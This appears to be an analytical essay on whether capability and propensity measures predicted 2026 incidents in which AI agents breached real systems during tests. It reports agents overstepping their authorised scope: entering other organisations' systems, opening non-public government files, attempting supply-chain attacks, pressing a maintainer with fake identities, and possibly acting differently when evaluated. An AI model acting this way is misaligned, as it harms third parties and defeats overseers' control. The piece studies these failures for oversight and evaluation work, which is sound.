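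Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anthropic now counts four incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

These failures came mainly from the test environment. They are weak evidence about propensity, because an agent that attacks what it believes to be a simulated company may be doing what the test requires. Better capability scores would not have helped predict them. A check for an open connection before each test would have been a better indicator than any score, because it would have looked for the actual cause.

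Anthropic searched its records for further cases. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the number of incidents if Claude is good at recognising its own misconduct.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister confirmed the intrusion and that the agent had opened both public and non-public files. The agent went beyond its task and reached a real system during a test, so the failure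 involved both propensity and the test environment.

If OpenAI had discovered the portal intrusion in June, it would have known before the Hugging Face breach in July that its agents were entering other organisations' systems. Anthropic's cases from April could have given the whole industry an even earlier warning. These events happened early enough to serve as leading indicators of the July breach, but the companies found them too late for anyone to use them.

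### Nineteen actions in AISI's own tests

AISI then had its own incident. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within an hour.

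Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

The conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, and had given the agents internet access to download tools. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The mistake explains only part of the problem, because the agent also misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct.

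On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published a study of a related propensity, cheating, which it defined as acting outside the scope of a task. It reported that every model it had tested attempted to cheat. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The study was a leading indicator, and it appeared on the same day that OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider whether agents should have open internet access.

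The cheating rates gave a general warning but were a poor guide to which model would cause trouble. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, yet Mythos 5, a later model from the same company, took most of the actions in the 2026 incidents. The study counted small and large breaches of the rules alike, and a model that rarely cheats may still commit a serious one.

AISI's rate of 10 in 122 runs is far higher than Anthropic's four incidents in millions of transcripts, but a regulator could not compare the two without knowing how many agents had an opportunity to do harm. All of AISI's agents could reach the internet, whereas a web address in one of Anthropic's transcripts does not mean that the agent could open it.

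### Which indicators led

| Incident | Measured beforehand | Happened | Discovered | Result | Turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Hacking ability; early signs of agents leaving their environment | 11–13 July | 20 July by OpenAI; Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July | Ability scores and early signs led; the Critical classification lagged | Capability, propensity and environment |
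| Claude and several organisations | Hacking ability | From April | Disclosed in July; Anthropic later counted a fourth incident | Not covered | Environment |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Hacking ability | June | August | Not covered | Propensity and environment |
| AISI's hacking challenge | Hacking ability; rates of cheating | 25–28 July | 28 July | Cheating rates led by four days | Propensity and environment |

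The table counts an indicator as covering a failure only if it measured something the failure depended on. CyberScoop reports a further case at Irregular, a private testing company, where a configuration mistake gave OpenAI's models internet access on 29 July and they exploited a real website. That would be another test-environment failure that capability scores did not cover.

Five cases are too few to establish how reliable any of these indicators is, and the cases share causes. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in at least two of them, and testers commonly switch off safeguards when they measure hacking ability.

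Hindsight also makes the early signs, such as the alert of 27 June, look clearer than they were. Most alarms for rare failures are false, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was careless or whether the indicator is worth acting on without knowing how many alerts led to nothing.

Most of the facts come from the organisations that had the incidents. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total, while METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The European Commission had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been. If companies have missed some incidents, the table is biased towards failures that left obvious traces.

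### Two propensity tests that disagree

After the incidents, both AISI and OpenAI built tests to measure whether agents go beyond their authorised scope. The results for the same two OpenAI models point in opposite directions:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: cases in which the model went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |

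AISI's test simulated a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off and no connection to live systems. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack in any run.

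These percentages count only completed attacks, so they reflect both propensity and capability. A less skilled model that tried and failed would get a lower rate, so GPT-5.5's zero does not show that it was better behaved. Astra also often asked for permission, and sometimes took the automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval. That could reasonably be called a misunderstanding, though Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope explicitly.

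OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the released product's safeguards. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although they appear in the accompanying system card. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be correct, because Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations that resemble OpenAI's test but not in those that resemble AISI's. Evaluation awareness could also explain the difference. AISI considers it the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI acknowledges it as a limitation of its own.

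Because the two figures disagree, a regulator cannot treat either as "the propensity" of the model. The set-up can affect behaviour more than the choice of model does. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that agents compromised out-of-scope systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its released products. This supports a claim about customers' use of the model, but agents under test had been working without those protections.

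### A capability forecast that failed

The newest capability result shows how quickly such warnings go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

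The test had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking in from outside, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over such a network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in.

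Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their risks. This was a sensible use of a capability measure, because defenders can prepare for an attack without knowing which model or person will attempt it.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI acted on a propensity measure in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to a concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models.

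This is the year's clearest case of a leading indicator changing a decision. The test measured a tendency that had contributed to earlier incidents, and OpenAI had the result before release, in time to prevent harm to users.

Because OpenAI withheld the model, nobody can observe whether it would have attacked another organisation or whether the safeguards would have stopped it. Suppose ten models fail such a test and seven of them would have caused an incident. If developers withhold all ten, they will see ten alarms and no incidents, just as if every alarm had been false. The more consistently developers act on an indicator's warnings, the less they can learn from public incidents about whether it works.

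To check whether its internal test predicts behaviour in a more realistic setting, a developer could put models that failed and models that passed in a sealed environment with realistic decoy systems, and compare how often each group attacks the decoys. A model that recognised the decoys could make the comparison unreliable. Releasing some of the failed models at random instead would be unethical.

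Holding back a release also does not prevent harm during development. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for the public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI now blocks internal use of a model until it has passed an alignment evaluation. Deciding earlier is more useful, although it also makes the evaluation a target.
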